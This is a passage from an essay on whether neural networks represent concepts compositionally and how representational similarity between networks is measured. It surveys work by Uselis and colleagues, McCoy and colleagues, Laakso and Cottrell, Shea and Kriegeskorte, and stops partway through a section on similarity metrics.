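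$$\text{TRE} = \min_{\eta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \delta\big(f(x),\ \hat f_\eta(D(x))\big)$$

Here $\hat f_\eta(D(x))$ is the vector built up along the tree, $\delta$ measures distance and $N$ is the number of inputs. An error of zero means the parts and the chosen operation fully account for the representation.

The operation must be restricted because, if any operation is allowed and every input has its own tree, we can always get zero error by defining an operation that returns the right vector for each tree. Pelletier raised the same problem about sentences, where a theorist who can choose the structure freely can make any language compositional. Tree reconstruction error is informative only if someone has fixed both the parts and the way they combine.

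### Why generalising to new combinations can force a sum

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) give a better reason to expect sums of vectors in a network than that sums are convenient for researchers. They ask what properties a network's activation vectors must have for a simple classifier trained on some combinations of concepts to work on all the others. For example, a system that has seen many pictures of cats on people should still recognise the person in a picture of a person on a cat.

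They describe each input by $k$ concepts, each with $n$ possible values, so there are $n^k$ combinations. For each concept they train a linear probe, which they call a readout, on a permitted sample of the combinations. They then impose three conditions. Divisibility requires that, for every combination, the readouts classify some point in activation space as that combination. It does not constrain where the real inputs fall. Transferability requires that readouts trained on any permitted sample classify every combination correctly, including those outside the sample. Stability requires that readouts trained on different permitted samples assign the same probabilities to every input. For example, retraining on another permitted sample should not change the probability of "dog" for a picture of a cat.

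The theorem covers concepts with two values each and readouts trained by gradient descent on the standard cross-entropy loss. The permitted samples are either all those with one more than half of the combinations, or all those consisting of an anchor object together with the $k$ objects that differ from it in exactly one concept. If the three conditions hold, the activation vector for a combination $c$ must be a sum with one term per concept,

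$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i},$$

and the step from one value of a concept to the other, $u_{i,1}-u_{i,0}$, must be perpendicular to the corresponding step for every other concept.

The proof is easiest to follow with the anchor samples, in each of which exactly one object has the minority value of concept $i$. Gradient descent on data that a straight boundary can separate tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, and the nearest objects on each side lie on the edge of that margin. Uselis and colleagues fix the scale so that an object on the edge scores +1 or −1. The minority object is alone on its side, so it must be on the edge. A different anchor has a different object alone on its side, but the boundary for concept $i$ stays the same because of stability. Since every object is alone for some anchor, every object scores exactly +1 or −1 on concept $i$, whatever its values for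 the other concepts.

The widest-margin boundary is also perpendicular to the shortest line between the lone object and the region spanned by the objects on the other side. Uselis and colleagues compare the samples around two objects that differ only in concept $i$ and show that this line must join those two objects. Its length and direction depend only on the readout's weight vector $w_i$, which is the same for all samples. So flipping concept $i$ always moves the activation vector by the same step, $2w_i/\lVert w_i\rVert^2$, and any object's vector is a starting vector plus one such step for each flipped concept. Flipping a different concept must leave the score for $i$ unchanged, so the two steps must be perpendicular.

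The theorem depends mainly on stability. Without it, linear readouts can classify every combination perfectly even when no sum of parts fits the vectors well. Uselis and colleagues construct such cases, including one in which a sum explains only 32% of the variance. They describe stability as an idealisation that real systems may meet only approximately, and leave the approximate case for later work. They also hold the network fixed and retrain only the readouts. The theorem therefore covers networks whose concepts can be read off linearly, with the same result from any adequate sample. It does not establish that every network that handles new combinations has additive representations. Conversely, if the vectors are additive with perpendicular steps, readouts trained on either kind of sample will transfer and be stable.

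Linear readouts can classify all combinations of $k$ concepts correctly only if the activation vectors have at least $k$ dimensions, however many values each concept has. Each two-valued concept contributes one flat boundary, and $k$ such concepts require $2^k$ regions, one for each combination. In $d$ dimensions, $k$ boundaries make at most $\sum_{r=0}^{d}\binom{k}{r}$ regions, which is less than $2^k$ when $d<k$. For instance, three straight lines divide a sheet of paper into at most seven regions, but three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations.

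This bound is compatible with the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network stores more features than it has numbers. The bound applies only if every combination of features has to be readable, whereas superposition relies on only a few features being active at once. A network could store far more than $k$ features in $k$ numbers as long as most combinations never occur, but some combinations absent from the network's training data may then be unreadable by any linear probe.

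### How closely vision models fit the sum

Uselis and colleagues checked for this structure in several families of trained image models. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match pictures with captions, and DINO learns from pictures alone. The test images came from datasets that vary a fixed list of properties, such as dSprites, which shows simple figures that differ in colour, shape, size, orientation and horizontal and vertical position. To estimate the vector for a value such as "red", they averaged the activation vectors of all the red images. They then added up the vectors for each image's properties and measured what fraction of the variance in the real activation vectors the sums explained. This fraction, $R^2$, is 1 when the sums are exact.

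Before calculating this score, the researchers kept only the directions that the readouts use, so that information about other things would not count against the models. They also rescaled the space to give every direction equal variance, because otherwise one dominant concept can inflate the score and hide the failure of another. In an invented example with two concepts, a representation with no information about one of them scored 0.991 before rescaling and 0.564 after.

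The trained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline, and each model beat the baseline on every dataset. The steps for different concepts were also close to perpendicular. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. Sums of parts therefore explain about half of the variance in these models' representations.

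To see whether the structure matters for generalisation, the researchers trained readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen combinations. Models with a higher $R^2$ were also more accurate on the unseen combinations in all three of the main datasets. The trend held across different training sample sizes, though it flattened where accuracy was near its ceiling. We would expect this from the theorem, but it is a correlation across about thirty existing models, which also differ in size and training data. A generally better model could score higher on both measures. It would be stronger evidence if reorganising one model's representations changed its accuracy.

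### Filler-role structure in language models

McCoy and colleagues looked for tensor products in networks that nobody had designed to use them. They trained a tensor product model to imitate a target network's activation vectors, then replaced the originals with the imitations and checked whether the network still gave the right answer. This test goes further than measuring how closely the vectors match. Success is informative because a network could represent its input in ways that no tensor product can match.

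They began with small networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. The letters were the fillers, and they tried five sets of roles. One set numbered positions from the left and another from the right. A "bidirectional" set did both, so the M in "Q M Z C" is second from the left and third from the right. Another identified each position by the neighbouring letters. The last gave every letter the same role, which discards the order. The bidirectional roles worked in all twelve combinations of task and network type, with an average accuracy of 97.3% in the worst case and above 99% in the others. The roles that discard order failed on all three tasks, but they worked for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. The number of roles did not explain the bidirectional scheme's success, because it had only 21 and the neighbouring-letter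 scheme, with 729, did worse.

The largest experiment tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short computer programs and three kinds of grammatical rewriting. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors for the variable part of each problem, at every layer. With roles designed for each task, the altered model's accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of the original's on all six tasks.

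They also edited single parts of the representation. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for *polite* as a modifier of the object and added the vector for *polite* as a modifier of the subject. GPT-OSS then usually responded as if the economists were polite. Across 31 types of edit, the model behaved as predicted about 90% of the time. This shows that the model uses the structure, which approximating its vectors well would not be enough to show.

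A network could pass the tests so far by having one unanalysed feature for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object", with nothing in common between them, though this would require a large and inefficient vocabulary. McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld certain pairs when they trained the imitation. For instance, they never showed it C in third place, then tested it on lists with C in that position. The imitation can only succeed if the target network binds C to third place in the way it binds other letters, and they confirmed this on networks whose structure they already knew. Without such a regularity, the imitation could do no better on $n$ unfamiliar pairs than guess how the leftover fillers match the leftover positions, with a 1 in $n!$ chance of being right. The imitations generally did much better than that, except for those of the standard transformers that interleaved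 letters and of GPT-OSS on arithmetic, where unanalysed features remain a possibility.

The tensor product imitations also fit the networks imperfectly. For several language models, McCoy and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a complex sentence from the model's activation vector at the final full stop. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder was right 71% of the time with the model's own vectors and 96% of the time with the imitations. They take this to mean that the network holds a noisy version of a symbolic structure and the imitation holds a clean one. They conclude that networks approximate symbol systems without implementing them exactly, a position between that of Fodor and Pylyshyn and that of researchers who would do without symbols altogether.

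### What successes and failures in behaviour show

Woydt and colleagues are much more sceptical and conclude that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge still stands. Their evidence comes from a transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented in 2023 as an answer to that challenge. Lake and Baroni trained it on many small invented languages. In each episode, the network sees a few nonsense phrases with their translations into coloured symbols and has to translate new phrases by the same hidden rules.

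Woydt and colleagues reran the trained network ten times on each query. On the three worst episodes, it gave the right answer only 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. In one, it confused a word meaning "repeat twice" with a word meaning "repeat three times", although the examples distinguished them. On a different episode, with test phrases written by the researchers, it got an ambiguous phrase right in six of ten runs and consistently misread other phrases with a similar structure. They also found that 179 of 200 validation episodes used a combination of rules that had occurred in training, ignoring which words and colours stood for what, so the network's successes might be partly due to memory.

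These are real failures, but the three worst episodes and some specially written phrases give little idea of typical performance. Woydt and colleagues also hold that a successful system should consistently avoid unsystematic errors, a standard that people might not meet either. Their evidence is about behaviour, though they write that judging compositional skill requires either examining internal representations directly or testing thoroughly on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

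Thomas Griffiths and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, also rely on behaviour, but they start from successes. Modern networks combine ideas, produce new things and learn quickly from few examples, abilities that had been some of the strongest evidence that human minds are symbolic. Griffiths and colleagues argue that if networks have these abilities too, the abilities no longer show that human thought uses symbols. They see a different role for symbolic systems such as language and programming, which people use to produce the text and code that networks learn from.

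The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they object to different claims. Woydt and colleagues dispute that a particular training method reliably produces systematic behaviour, while Griffiths and colleagues object to inferring symbols from such behaviour when it does occur. The tensor product paper, which McCoy co-wrote, as he did *Whither symbols*, examines networks' internal representations and so adds evidence that neither behavioural argument provides.

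McCoy and colleagues point out that a network could represent the combinations in its training data compositionally and still fail on new ones. Their example is a simple model that stores a separate vector for each word. Training may arrange these vectors so that *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands near *queen*. But if *queen* had never occurred in training, training could not have moved its vector to the right place.

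### Whose parts?

In all of this work, people chose the parts. Uselis and colleagues define a compositional model relative to a given list of concepts, and their datasets come with such a list. Jacob Andreas's measure requires trees as input. McCoy and colleagues supply the fillers and roles themselves, and say they aim to find out how networks represent features, not which features networks have. A successful imitation does not show which features a network has, since bidirectional roles can also imitate a network that only counts from the left.

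Models A and B show how much the result can depend on the choice of parts. Both represent four objects by two numbers, the first of which is colour. The second number is shape in A and $m$ in B, where $m$ groups the red square with the blue circle. A sum of a colour vector and a shape vector explains all of A's variance. In B, the same kind of sum predicts the first number exactly, but $m$ averages ½ across red objects, blue objects, circles and squares alike, so the best prediction of the second number is always ½. The two numbers have equal variance, so the sum explains half of B's variance. Tree reconstruction error, computed with addition and squared distance, is 0 for A and ¼ for B. If we use colour and $m$ as the parts instead, the two models' scores are swapped.

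Generalisation to an unseen combination reverses in the same way. Suppose we train a linear readout of shape on the red circle, the red square and the blue circle, then test it on the blue square. In A, the three training objects are at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The widest-margin readout scores an object as $2z_2-1$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the object's two numbers and a positive score means "square". The blue square is at (1, 1) and scores +1, which is correct. In B, the training objects are at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the readout is $-2z_1+2z_2-1$. The blue square is at (1, 0) and scores −3, so it is wrongly classified as a circle. The table adds the same calculation for $m$, where a positive score means $m=1$.

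| Property | Correct answer for the blue square | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Square (positive) | +1, right | −3, wrong |
| $m$ | $m=0$ (negative) | +3, wrong | −1, right |

Better training would not fix the shape readout in B. Any linear score $h$ satisfies $h(1,0)=h(0,0)+h(1,1)-h(0,1)$ at the corners of the unit square. A readout that classifies the three training objects correctly gives both circles a negative score and the red square a positive one. The right-hand side is then negative, so the readout must misclassify the blue square as a circle.

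This is the smallest case of the theorem's set-up. With two concepts, any three of the four objects form a permitted sample of both kinds. Model B fails transferability for colour and shape but meets all three conditions for colour and $m$. An experimenter who tested only colour and shape might therefore report that B has no compositional structure. A failed test on human labels shows that a model does not combine those particular parts in that way, but it may combine others.

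The number of other candidates grows quickly with the number of properties. There are three ways to choose two yes-or-no properties that together identify four objects, 840 ways to choose three that identify eight, and about 54 billion ways to choose four that identify sixteen. Most of these choices would look as odd to us as $m$ does. If a model's vectors have exactly the form the theorem describes, only one choice makes the sum exact, so the vectors themselves give a reason to prefer that set of parts. But a researcher who begins with a list of four properties that humans use tests only one of the 54 billion choices.

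The vision models' scores of 0.4 to 0.6 are ambiguous for this reason. B scores 0.5 on colour and shape, and rescaling its space would not change that, because its two numbers already have equal variance and are uncorrelated. A score in this range could therefore mean that a model represents the human properties imprecisely, or that it represents different properties precisely. The readouts partly help to distinguish these cases. On dSprites, some of the image models came close to perfect accuracy on unseen combinations, which B could never do for shape. These models evidently have something like the human properties, though the unexplained half of the variance might still contain other structure.

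When McCoy and colleagues imitated language models' vectors for the full stop after a complex sentence, roles based on grammar did worse than roles based on each word's position, counted from both ends of the sentence. A linguist who had tried only the grammatical roles would have underestimated how orderly the vectors were. Word position is a familiar idea, though a linguist would not have tried it first. Other researchers have looked for features much further from human categories.

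A different choice of parts can't explain every failure. If Lake and Baroni's network had divided its phrases in an unusual but consistent way, it should have given the same wrong answer each time. Instead, it got one query right in six runs out of ten, which looks more like noise. To defend a model's compositionality after a failed test, someone has to propose other parts and show that they transfer to new combinations, as $m$ does in B.

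## Can comparing distances show that two networks share a concept?

Comparing distances lets researchers compare two networks without first deciding what the networks' parts might be, as they must when they test a network for colour and shape. They give both networks the same inputs and check whether inputs that are close together in one network's activation space are also close together in the other's. If they are, the two networks arrange the inputs similarly, whatever their parts may be.

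The method came out of a dispute about meaning. In 1989 Paul Churchland proposed that the closer two activation vectors are in a network's activation space, the more similar their meanings. Fodor and Lepore named this view state-space semantics. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) point out in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that the view has some support from psychology, since it would explain why people largely agree about which things are similar, recognise a word faster just after a related one, and find some members of a category more typical than others.

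One of Churchland's examples was a space of faces. Each dimension stands for a property that affects how alike faces look, such as the width of the nose. A face's position on a dimension is the degree to which the system represents it as having that property. Churchland drew the space with three dimensions but guessed that people use at least twenty. Fodor and Lepore note that whether nearby faces look alike depends on the choice of dimensions. If we replaced the width of the nose with the weight of the face's owner, faces that were close together in the space would no longer look alike.

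### When two spaces count as the same

In their 1992 book *Holism*, Fodor and Lepore asked when two people have the same space. Churchland's theory compares positions within one space, and two spaces are the same only if their dimensions are the same. But deciding whether two dimensions have the same meaning is "surely just the old semantic identity problem back again", which a theory based on similarity was supposed to avoid.

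They also asked what gives the dimensions their meaning. Position in a further space can't do this, because the dimensions of that space would need a meaning too. Churchland later appealed to causal relations between the dimensions and the world. Fodor and Lepore replied that if a dimension can mean *red* because of its causal relation to red things, the concept DOG can mean *dog* because of its causal relation to dogs, whatever its position in the space.

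Laakso and Cottrell agreed with Churchland that a representation's relations to other representations fix its meaning, but they denied that anyone needs to know what the dimensions mean. On their account, points in two spaces represent the same thing if and only if they have the same distance relations to the other points in their respective spaces.

Researchers already had an informal way to look at such relations. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained a network called NETtalk to pronounce English text, then arranged its activation vectors in a tree, joining the closest vectors first. The tree grouped hard "c" sounds with "k" sounds, and its broadest division was between vowels and consonants. One can compare two such trees by eye, but Laakso and Cottrell wanted a numerical comparison.

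Their method measures the distance between every pair of activation vectors in each network. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the vectors that stimulus $i$ produces in the two networks, the score is the correlation between the two sets of distances:

$$r=\operatorname{corr}\big(\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert,\ \lVert y_i-y_j\rVert\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j$$

With $m$ stimuli there are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. A score near 0 means the two sets of distances are unrelated, and the highest possible score is 1. Rotating, reflecting or shifting a space leaves its distances unchanged, and correlation ignores overall scale. The two networks can have different numbers of neurons, because the comparison uses only distances.

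The measure can distinguish model A, which represents the four coloured objects by colour and shape, from model B, which uses colour and $m$. In A, the two pairs of objects that differ in both colour and shape are $\sqrt2$ apart, and the other four pairs are 1 apart. In B, the two circles are $\sqrt2$ apart, as are the two squares, and the other four pairs are 1 apart. No pair is $\sqrt2$ apart in both models, and the correlation between the two sets of distances is −0.5.

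### The colour experiments

Laakso and Cottrell tried the measure on small networks that classified 627 colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. The data for each sample were readings of its light at different wavelengths. Each network had three hidden units, the neurons between the input and the output. The comparison used the activation vectors at that layer and covered all 196,251 pairs of samples.

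They encoded the samples in four ways, which they likened to the sensory systems of different species. The "real" encoding gave the network 12 readings as decimals between 0 and 1. The "binary" encoding wrote each reading as eight binary digits, and the "Gaussian" encoding spread it over five inputs as a bump centred on its value. The "sequential" encoding left out the readings and gave only the three digits of the sample's number in the list. Because the list was ordered by colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows, the number was a rough guide to the colour.

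Each encoding had five networks, trained from different random starting points. Correlations between networks that shared an encoding were above 0.87. Most comparisons between networks with different encodings also gave high scores, as the table shows.

| Encodings compared | Correlation of distances between inputs | Correlation of distances in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Real and Gaussian | Nearly 1 | Above 0.8 |
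| Binary and either of these | About 0.6 | Above 0.8 |
| Sequential and any other | Almost none | Somewhat lower |

A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using only the sequential encoding and a fuller version of the real encoding with all 61 original readings. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the larger networks, hidden-layer distances in networks of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.934 for each encoding. The correlation between hidden-layer distances and input distances averaged only 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one, so the networks had not simply copied their inputs.

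Laakso and Cottrell concluded that individuals with different sense organs and different numbers of neurons may represent the world in similar ways. Their evidence about numbers of neurons is good, at least for this task, but their evidence about sense organs is weaker because three of the four "species" had similar senses to begin with. They had expected the encodings to differ more, since colours that people would group together were scattered in the input data. The binary networks are a partial exception, whose correlation rose from about 0.6 at the input to above 0.8 in the hidden layer.

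The sequential encoding was the only one that was very different from the others, and it did worst. In the second experiment, the correlation between sequential and real networks was only about 0.3, no higher than the correlations between hidden layers and inputs that Laakso and Cottrell called low. They thought shorter training was probably the cause, which may be right, but they did not test this by training the networks for longer.

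The other weakness is that every network learned the same five human labels. Training on labels tends to bring samples with the same label together, which alone can produce a high score. Suppose that training has worked perfectly, so that all samples of one colour have the same activation vector and each of the three hidden units is always at 0 or 1. The five colours then occupy five of the eight corners of a cube. Suppose also that four of these corners are all $\sqrt2$ apart, and that a second network uses the same five corners but assigns the colours to them at random. The two networks match only in which samples they group together, but the correlation between their distances is still about 0.87 on average. It is this high because about a fifth of all pairs have the same colour, and so have a distance of zero in both networks.

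The paper doesn't report a null baseline of this kind, meaning the score to expect when the networks share only their labels. The average of 0.934 leaves room for some agreement beyond what the labels produce, but less than if the baseline were zero. Shared labels don't guarantee a high score, since the second experiment produced a score of 0.3. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, cites work by Dawson and colleagues in which networks trained on the same task arranged its inputs quite differently. Still, Laakso and Cottrell's scores don't show how the networks would have divided up the colours without human labels.

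### Neurons are not dimensions of meaning

Churchland described this work as "a decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore. He praised measures that work despite differences in the connections, sensory inputs and "neural dimensionality" of two networks. Fodor and Lepore replied that they had asked a different question, which was how minds with different dimensions of *meaning* could have similar concepts. Each dimension of a neural space is a neuron, and a position on it is how active that neuron is. Each dimension of a semantic space is a property, such as the width of a nose, and a position on it corresponds to a belief about the degree to which something has that property. They said that an account of how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states might be interesting but, like an account of how tubes and transistors can both be amplifiers, it has nothing in particular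 to do with meaning.

Churchland couldn't close the gap just by saying that mental states are brain states, which Fodor and Lepore were willing to grant for the sake of argument. That claim implies that two brain states of exactly the same kind have the same content. But brain states that merely correspond under some method of matching aren't of exactly the same kind, so a further argument is needed to show that they share content.

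Fodor and Lepore also thought that concepts could differ because their dimensions of meaning differ. Suppose you believe Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska then has a position on a dimension that my space lacks. The idea of a space doesn't determine how many such differences there can be before our concepts stop being similar. It also doesn't settle what happens when two people share their dimensions but weight them differently, as when one thinks being well read matters for philosophers and the other thinks it matters for engineers.

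In Fodor and Lepore's other example, my concept space has only three dimensions, for hardness, colour and weight. Yours has the same three, and our concepts of a rock have the same position on each. But you also have a dimension for animacy, and you think that rocks are much more animate than turtles. Fodor and Lepore doubted that our concepts of a rock would be similar, despite matching on every dimension we share.

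This example is effective against one of Churchland's proposals, which was to compare two systems within the part of the larger space that corresponds to the smaller one. It is less effective against Laakso and Cottrell, who compare distances in the whole of both spaces. Suppose that on the three shared dimensions a rock is 1 unit from a brick and 2 units from a turtle, and that you place bricks at 0 on animacy, turtles at 2 and rocks at 3. In your full space, the distance from rock to brick is $\sqrt{1^2+3^2}\approx 3.2$ and the distance from rock to turtle is $\sqrt{2^2+1^2}\approx 2.2$. Rocks are now closer to turtles than to bricks, and if the stimuli include all three, the correlation will be lower. But no principle fixes how low it must be before we have different concepts, so the question about Nebraska remains.

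Fodor and Lepore raised a similar problem about brain states. Suppose the activity of a group of neurons makes an animal flee. In a larger brain, the same neurons, connected to one another in the same way, may have a different function or none, depending on what else they are connected to. This problem does apply to Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which uses the activation vectors of one layer and leaves out what later layers do with them.

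### What a perfect match would guarantee

If every distance in one network were exactly proportional to the corresponding distance in another, some combination of rotating, reflecting, shifting and rescaling would turn the first set of points into the second. We could then convert any linear probe that separates cats from dogs in the first network into one that separates the same pictures in the second. Exactly the same distinctions among the tested inputs would therefore be available in both networks, and they would be equally easy to read out.

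A high but imperfect score guarantees much less, because a single score for a whole layer can hide the loss of a concept. Suppose one network places five colours at equal distances from one another, and a second network does the same except that it gives blue and purple the same activation vector, so it doesn't distinguish between them. If the colours have equal numbers of samples, the correlation between the two sets of distances is still 0.80.

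Even a perfect match in distances doesn't establish what the representations are about. Two networks with identical training, one on Earth and one on Putnam's Twin Earth, where the liquid called "water" isn't H2O, would have identical distances. Comparing those distances can't show whether the networks share a concept of water, because that depends on whether a concept is identified by its position among other concepts or by its cause.

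### Rabbits, rabbit parts and dog breeders

Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, argued that distances also do not determine the meanings of words for things in the same environment. He started from a puzzle by the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean *rabbit* or *undetached rabbit part*, since the two always appear together.

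Calvo Garzon imagined a network trained on sentences in this language that mean, in the ordinary translation, that a white rabbit or a white cat is present. Two more networks learn English translations, one with the ordinary sentences and the other with sentences about a white "99% undetached rabbit part" and a white "99% undetached cat part". The odd translation changes every noun in the same way, so "white" still relates to the word for rabbits as it does to the word for cats. Calvo Garzon predicted that both English networks would match the first network perfectly.

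Calvo Garzon was extending the distance test to networks that process sentences word by word, as Churchland had already done. Such a network's activation vector changes with each word, so a sentence traces a path through activation space. Churchland suggested that two networks have the same conceptual organisation if and only if we can rotate, shift or reflect one space so that corresponding paths coincide. He thought this would provide a criterion for accurate translation. If Calvo Garzon's prediction is right, the criterion allows more than one translation. The networks were a thought experiment, but the reasoning doesn't depend much on how they would behave in practice. A change that affects all the nouns alike can leave the relations between them intact. Requiring a concept to have the right causes wouldn't help much either, because whenever a rabbit is present, 99% of a rabbit is present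 too.

His other objection concerns collateral information, meaning the beliefs about something that vary with people's experience. A dog breeder and someone who has met only a few dogs may be equally good at telling dogs from other animals but have very different beliefs about them. Calvo Garzon compared them to two networks that learn to add two numbers between 0 and 0.5. One trains on examples whose sums are spread evenly over the possible range. The other trains on 14 examples, 12 of which have a sum between 0.2 and 0.4, and needs more practice to learn the same rule. He expected a low correlation between these two networks, but a good match between two networks trained on different sets of evenly spread examples.

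Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, concluded that Churchland's supporters could not use Laakso and Cottrell's simulations to answer Fodor and Lepore on this point. That conclusion seems right, since every network in those simulations learned from the same samples. Whether uneven training would reduce the correlation as much as he expected is an empirical question, but the thesis offers only an argument, with no measurement. If he was right, two systems could have a low score and still share a concept, as the breeder and the novice do.

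### Clusters as carriers of content

Shea tried to supply the argument that Fodor and Lepore had found missing, one that leads from the arrangement of activation vectors to their content. He proposed that clusters of activation vectors carry the content in a network. Many researchers had assumed instead that each neuron carries a small piece of content, and that an activation vector's content combines these pieces. On that assumption, adding a neuron changes the content of every vector. If clusters carry the content, networks with different numbers of neurons can have the same clusters.

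Shea's argument for clusters is that, because the connections between layers are fixed after training, vectors that are close together have similar effects on the next layer. This helps to explain how a network can classify samples that were not in its training data. A new sample often falls into an existing cluster, and Shea argued that it must do so because it shares some property with the training samples there. The cluster represents whichever property is common to its samples, distinguishes them from samples in other clusters, and is relevant to the network's task. If a sample without that property falls into the cluster, the network has misrepresented it.

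Clusters need not correspond to the labels used in training. NETtalk separated vowels from consonants, although its training concerned individual sounds. A network that Geoffrey Hinton trained to answer questions about family relationships became sensitive to people's age and nationality without being given either as a label. Shea expected most clusters to represent such familiar properties. He acknowledged that critics might attribute this to researchers looking only for familiar properties, and he called for tests on a wider range of networks.

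On this theory, if two networks learned to give the same outputs for the same samples, a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test is sufficient for them to share contents. A high score isn't necessary, because a cluster's content depends on which samples fall into it and not on where the other clusters are. Two networks might therefore have clusters with the same contents but arrange them differently in space. So Shea could accept that the breeder and the novice would get a low score and still say that both represent dogs.

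Shea's condition about outputs matters because what a hidden cluster represents depends on what the outputs represent, and the person who trains a classifier decides that. In the colour experiments, the contents the networks share therefore depend partly on the labels Laakso and Cottrell chose. These contents are also simpler than most concepts. A cluster represents something like "the thing in front of me is red", with no separate part for the thing or for the colour. Shea says that his theory does not cover conceptual representation, so two networks that share a cluster might still not share a concept that can combine with others.

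One of Shea's own examples casts doubt on whether matching distances are sufficient even for shared contents. Researchers trained a network to detect camouflaged tanks in photographs, but it failed on a new batch. The original photographs with tanks had been taken in the morning and those without tanks in the afternoon, and the network had become sensitive to the light. Suppose a second network learned from the same photographs but did detect tanks. Both networks could place the morning photographs in one cluster and the afternoon photographs in another, with perfectly matching distances. They would also give the same outputs for the same samples, as his condition requires.

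### The same idea in neuroscience

Neuroscientists who compare a brain with a computer model have the same difficulty as someone comparing two networks. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe it as the problem of matching the model's units to the channels of the brain data, which might be single neurons or the small regions that a brain scanner measures. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem in the way that Laakso and Cottrell did. Researchers present the same stimuli to both systems and, for each system, make a table of how different its responses to each pair of stimuli are. They then compare the two tables. The same method can compare people, brain regions, or humans and monkeys.

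In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues describe the method as a search for a second-order isomorphism. This is a match between the relations among responses in one system and those in the other, rather than a first-order match between the responses themselves.

*The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) explains that a table shows how well one could use the responses to tell the stimuli apart, but not what any individual neuron contributes. It also doesn't show whether the rest of the brain uses the differences between responses. This matters under the field's own definition of a representation, which Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) give as a pattern of brain activity that "serves the purpose of conveying information" about some mental content, in the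 context of the brain's overall function. Two matching tables provide evidence about the information in the activity, but not about whether the activity serves the purpose of conveying it.

Studies using the method have produced findings that are hard to reconcile, particularly when they compare primate vision with deep neural networks. Dujmović and colleagues trace these contradictions to mistaken inferences about mechanism. They show that two systems can get a high similarity score even though they work differently, so a high score alone is not enough to conclude that a network sees as a primate does.

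The two tank networks show how this can happen. Suppose each network gives one response to the photographs in one of its clusters and a different response to the rest. On the original photographs, their tables are identical and the correlation is 1. We then add photographs of tanks in the afternoon and empty scenes in the morning until there are equal numbers of all four kinds. One network divides the photographs by whether there is a tank and the other by the time of day, so in a large collection the correlation falls to about 0. Adding any number of photographs of the original two kinds would have left it at 1.

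## How is representational similarity measured now, and do models converge?

Correlating two tables of distances is one way to compare representations. The neuroscientist Alex Williams, in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, cites a review that found well over 30 methods in use. Every method measures some differences between two systems and ignores others, such as the order in which their neurons are numbered. Choosing a method therefore partly means deciding when two representations count as the same.

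### What each measure ignores

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) define most of the common measures in one notation. Let $X$ be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each of $n$ inputs and a column for each of the $d_x$ numbers in an activation vector. $Y$ is the corresponding table for a second network, with $d_y$ columns. We subtract each column's average, so that adding the same vector to every row makes no difference, and write $\lVert X\rVert_F$ for the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

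In canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a computer searches for a weighted sum of the first network's neurons and a weighted sum of the second's that rise and fall together as closely as possible across the inputs. It then searches for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The correlations it finds are the singular values of

$$\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2},$$

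where $\Sigma_{XY}$ holds the covariances between the two networks' neurons, and $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ hold those within each network. A common score is their average. CCA ignores every reversible linear change, including one that stretches some directions a thousandfold and leaves others alone. A direction that barely varies therefore counts as much as a dominant one. Some variants drop the low-variance directions first or give them less weight.

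Linear predictivity measures how much of the second network's variance a linear function of the first can explain:

$$R^2 = 1-\min_W \frac{\lVert Y-XW\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}$$

This measure ignores reversible linear changes to the first network and anything that the first network represents but the second doesn't. The score therefore depends on the direction of prediction. Suppose a network represents our four coloured objects by three numbers, for colour, shape and $m$. This network predicts model A perfectly, since A has only colour and shape, but A explains only two thirds of the network's variance. The Transmitter warns against treating predictive accuracy as similarity for this reason. A high score shows that one system has the information needed to reconstruct the other, but the two may organise that information quite differently.

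Model stitching, a related behavioural test, connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained map, often a linear one, and checks whether the combined network still does its task. It doesn't detect differences that the map can undo or that the later layers don't use.

Linear maps can also be too flexible. If a network has at least as many numbers per vector as there are inputs, a linear map can usually fit any targets, even random ones. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that convergence on a finite sample can become nearly trivial by such a permissive standard. Researchers therefore need to test the fitted map on inputs left out of the fit.

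Procrustes distance allows only rotations and reflections. If the two networks have the same number of dimensions, it is

$$d=\min_Q \lVert X-YQ\rVert_F,$$

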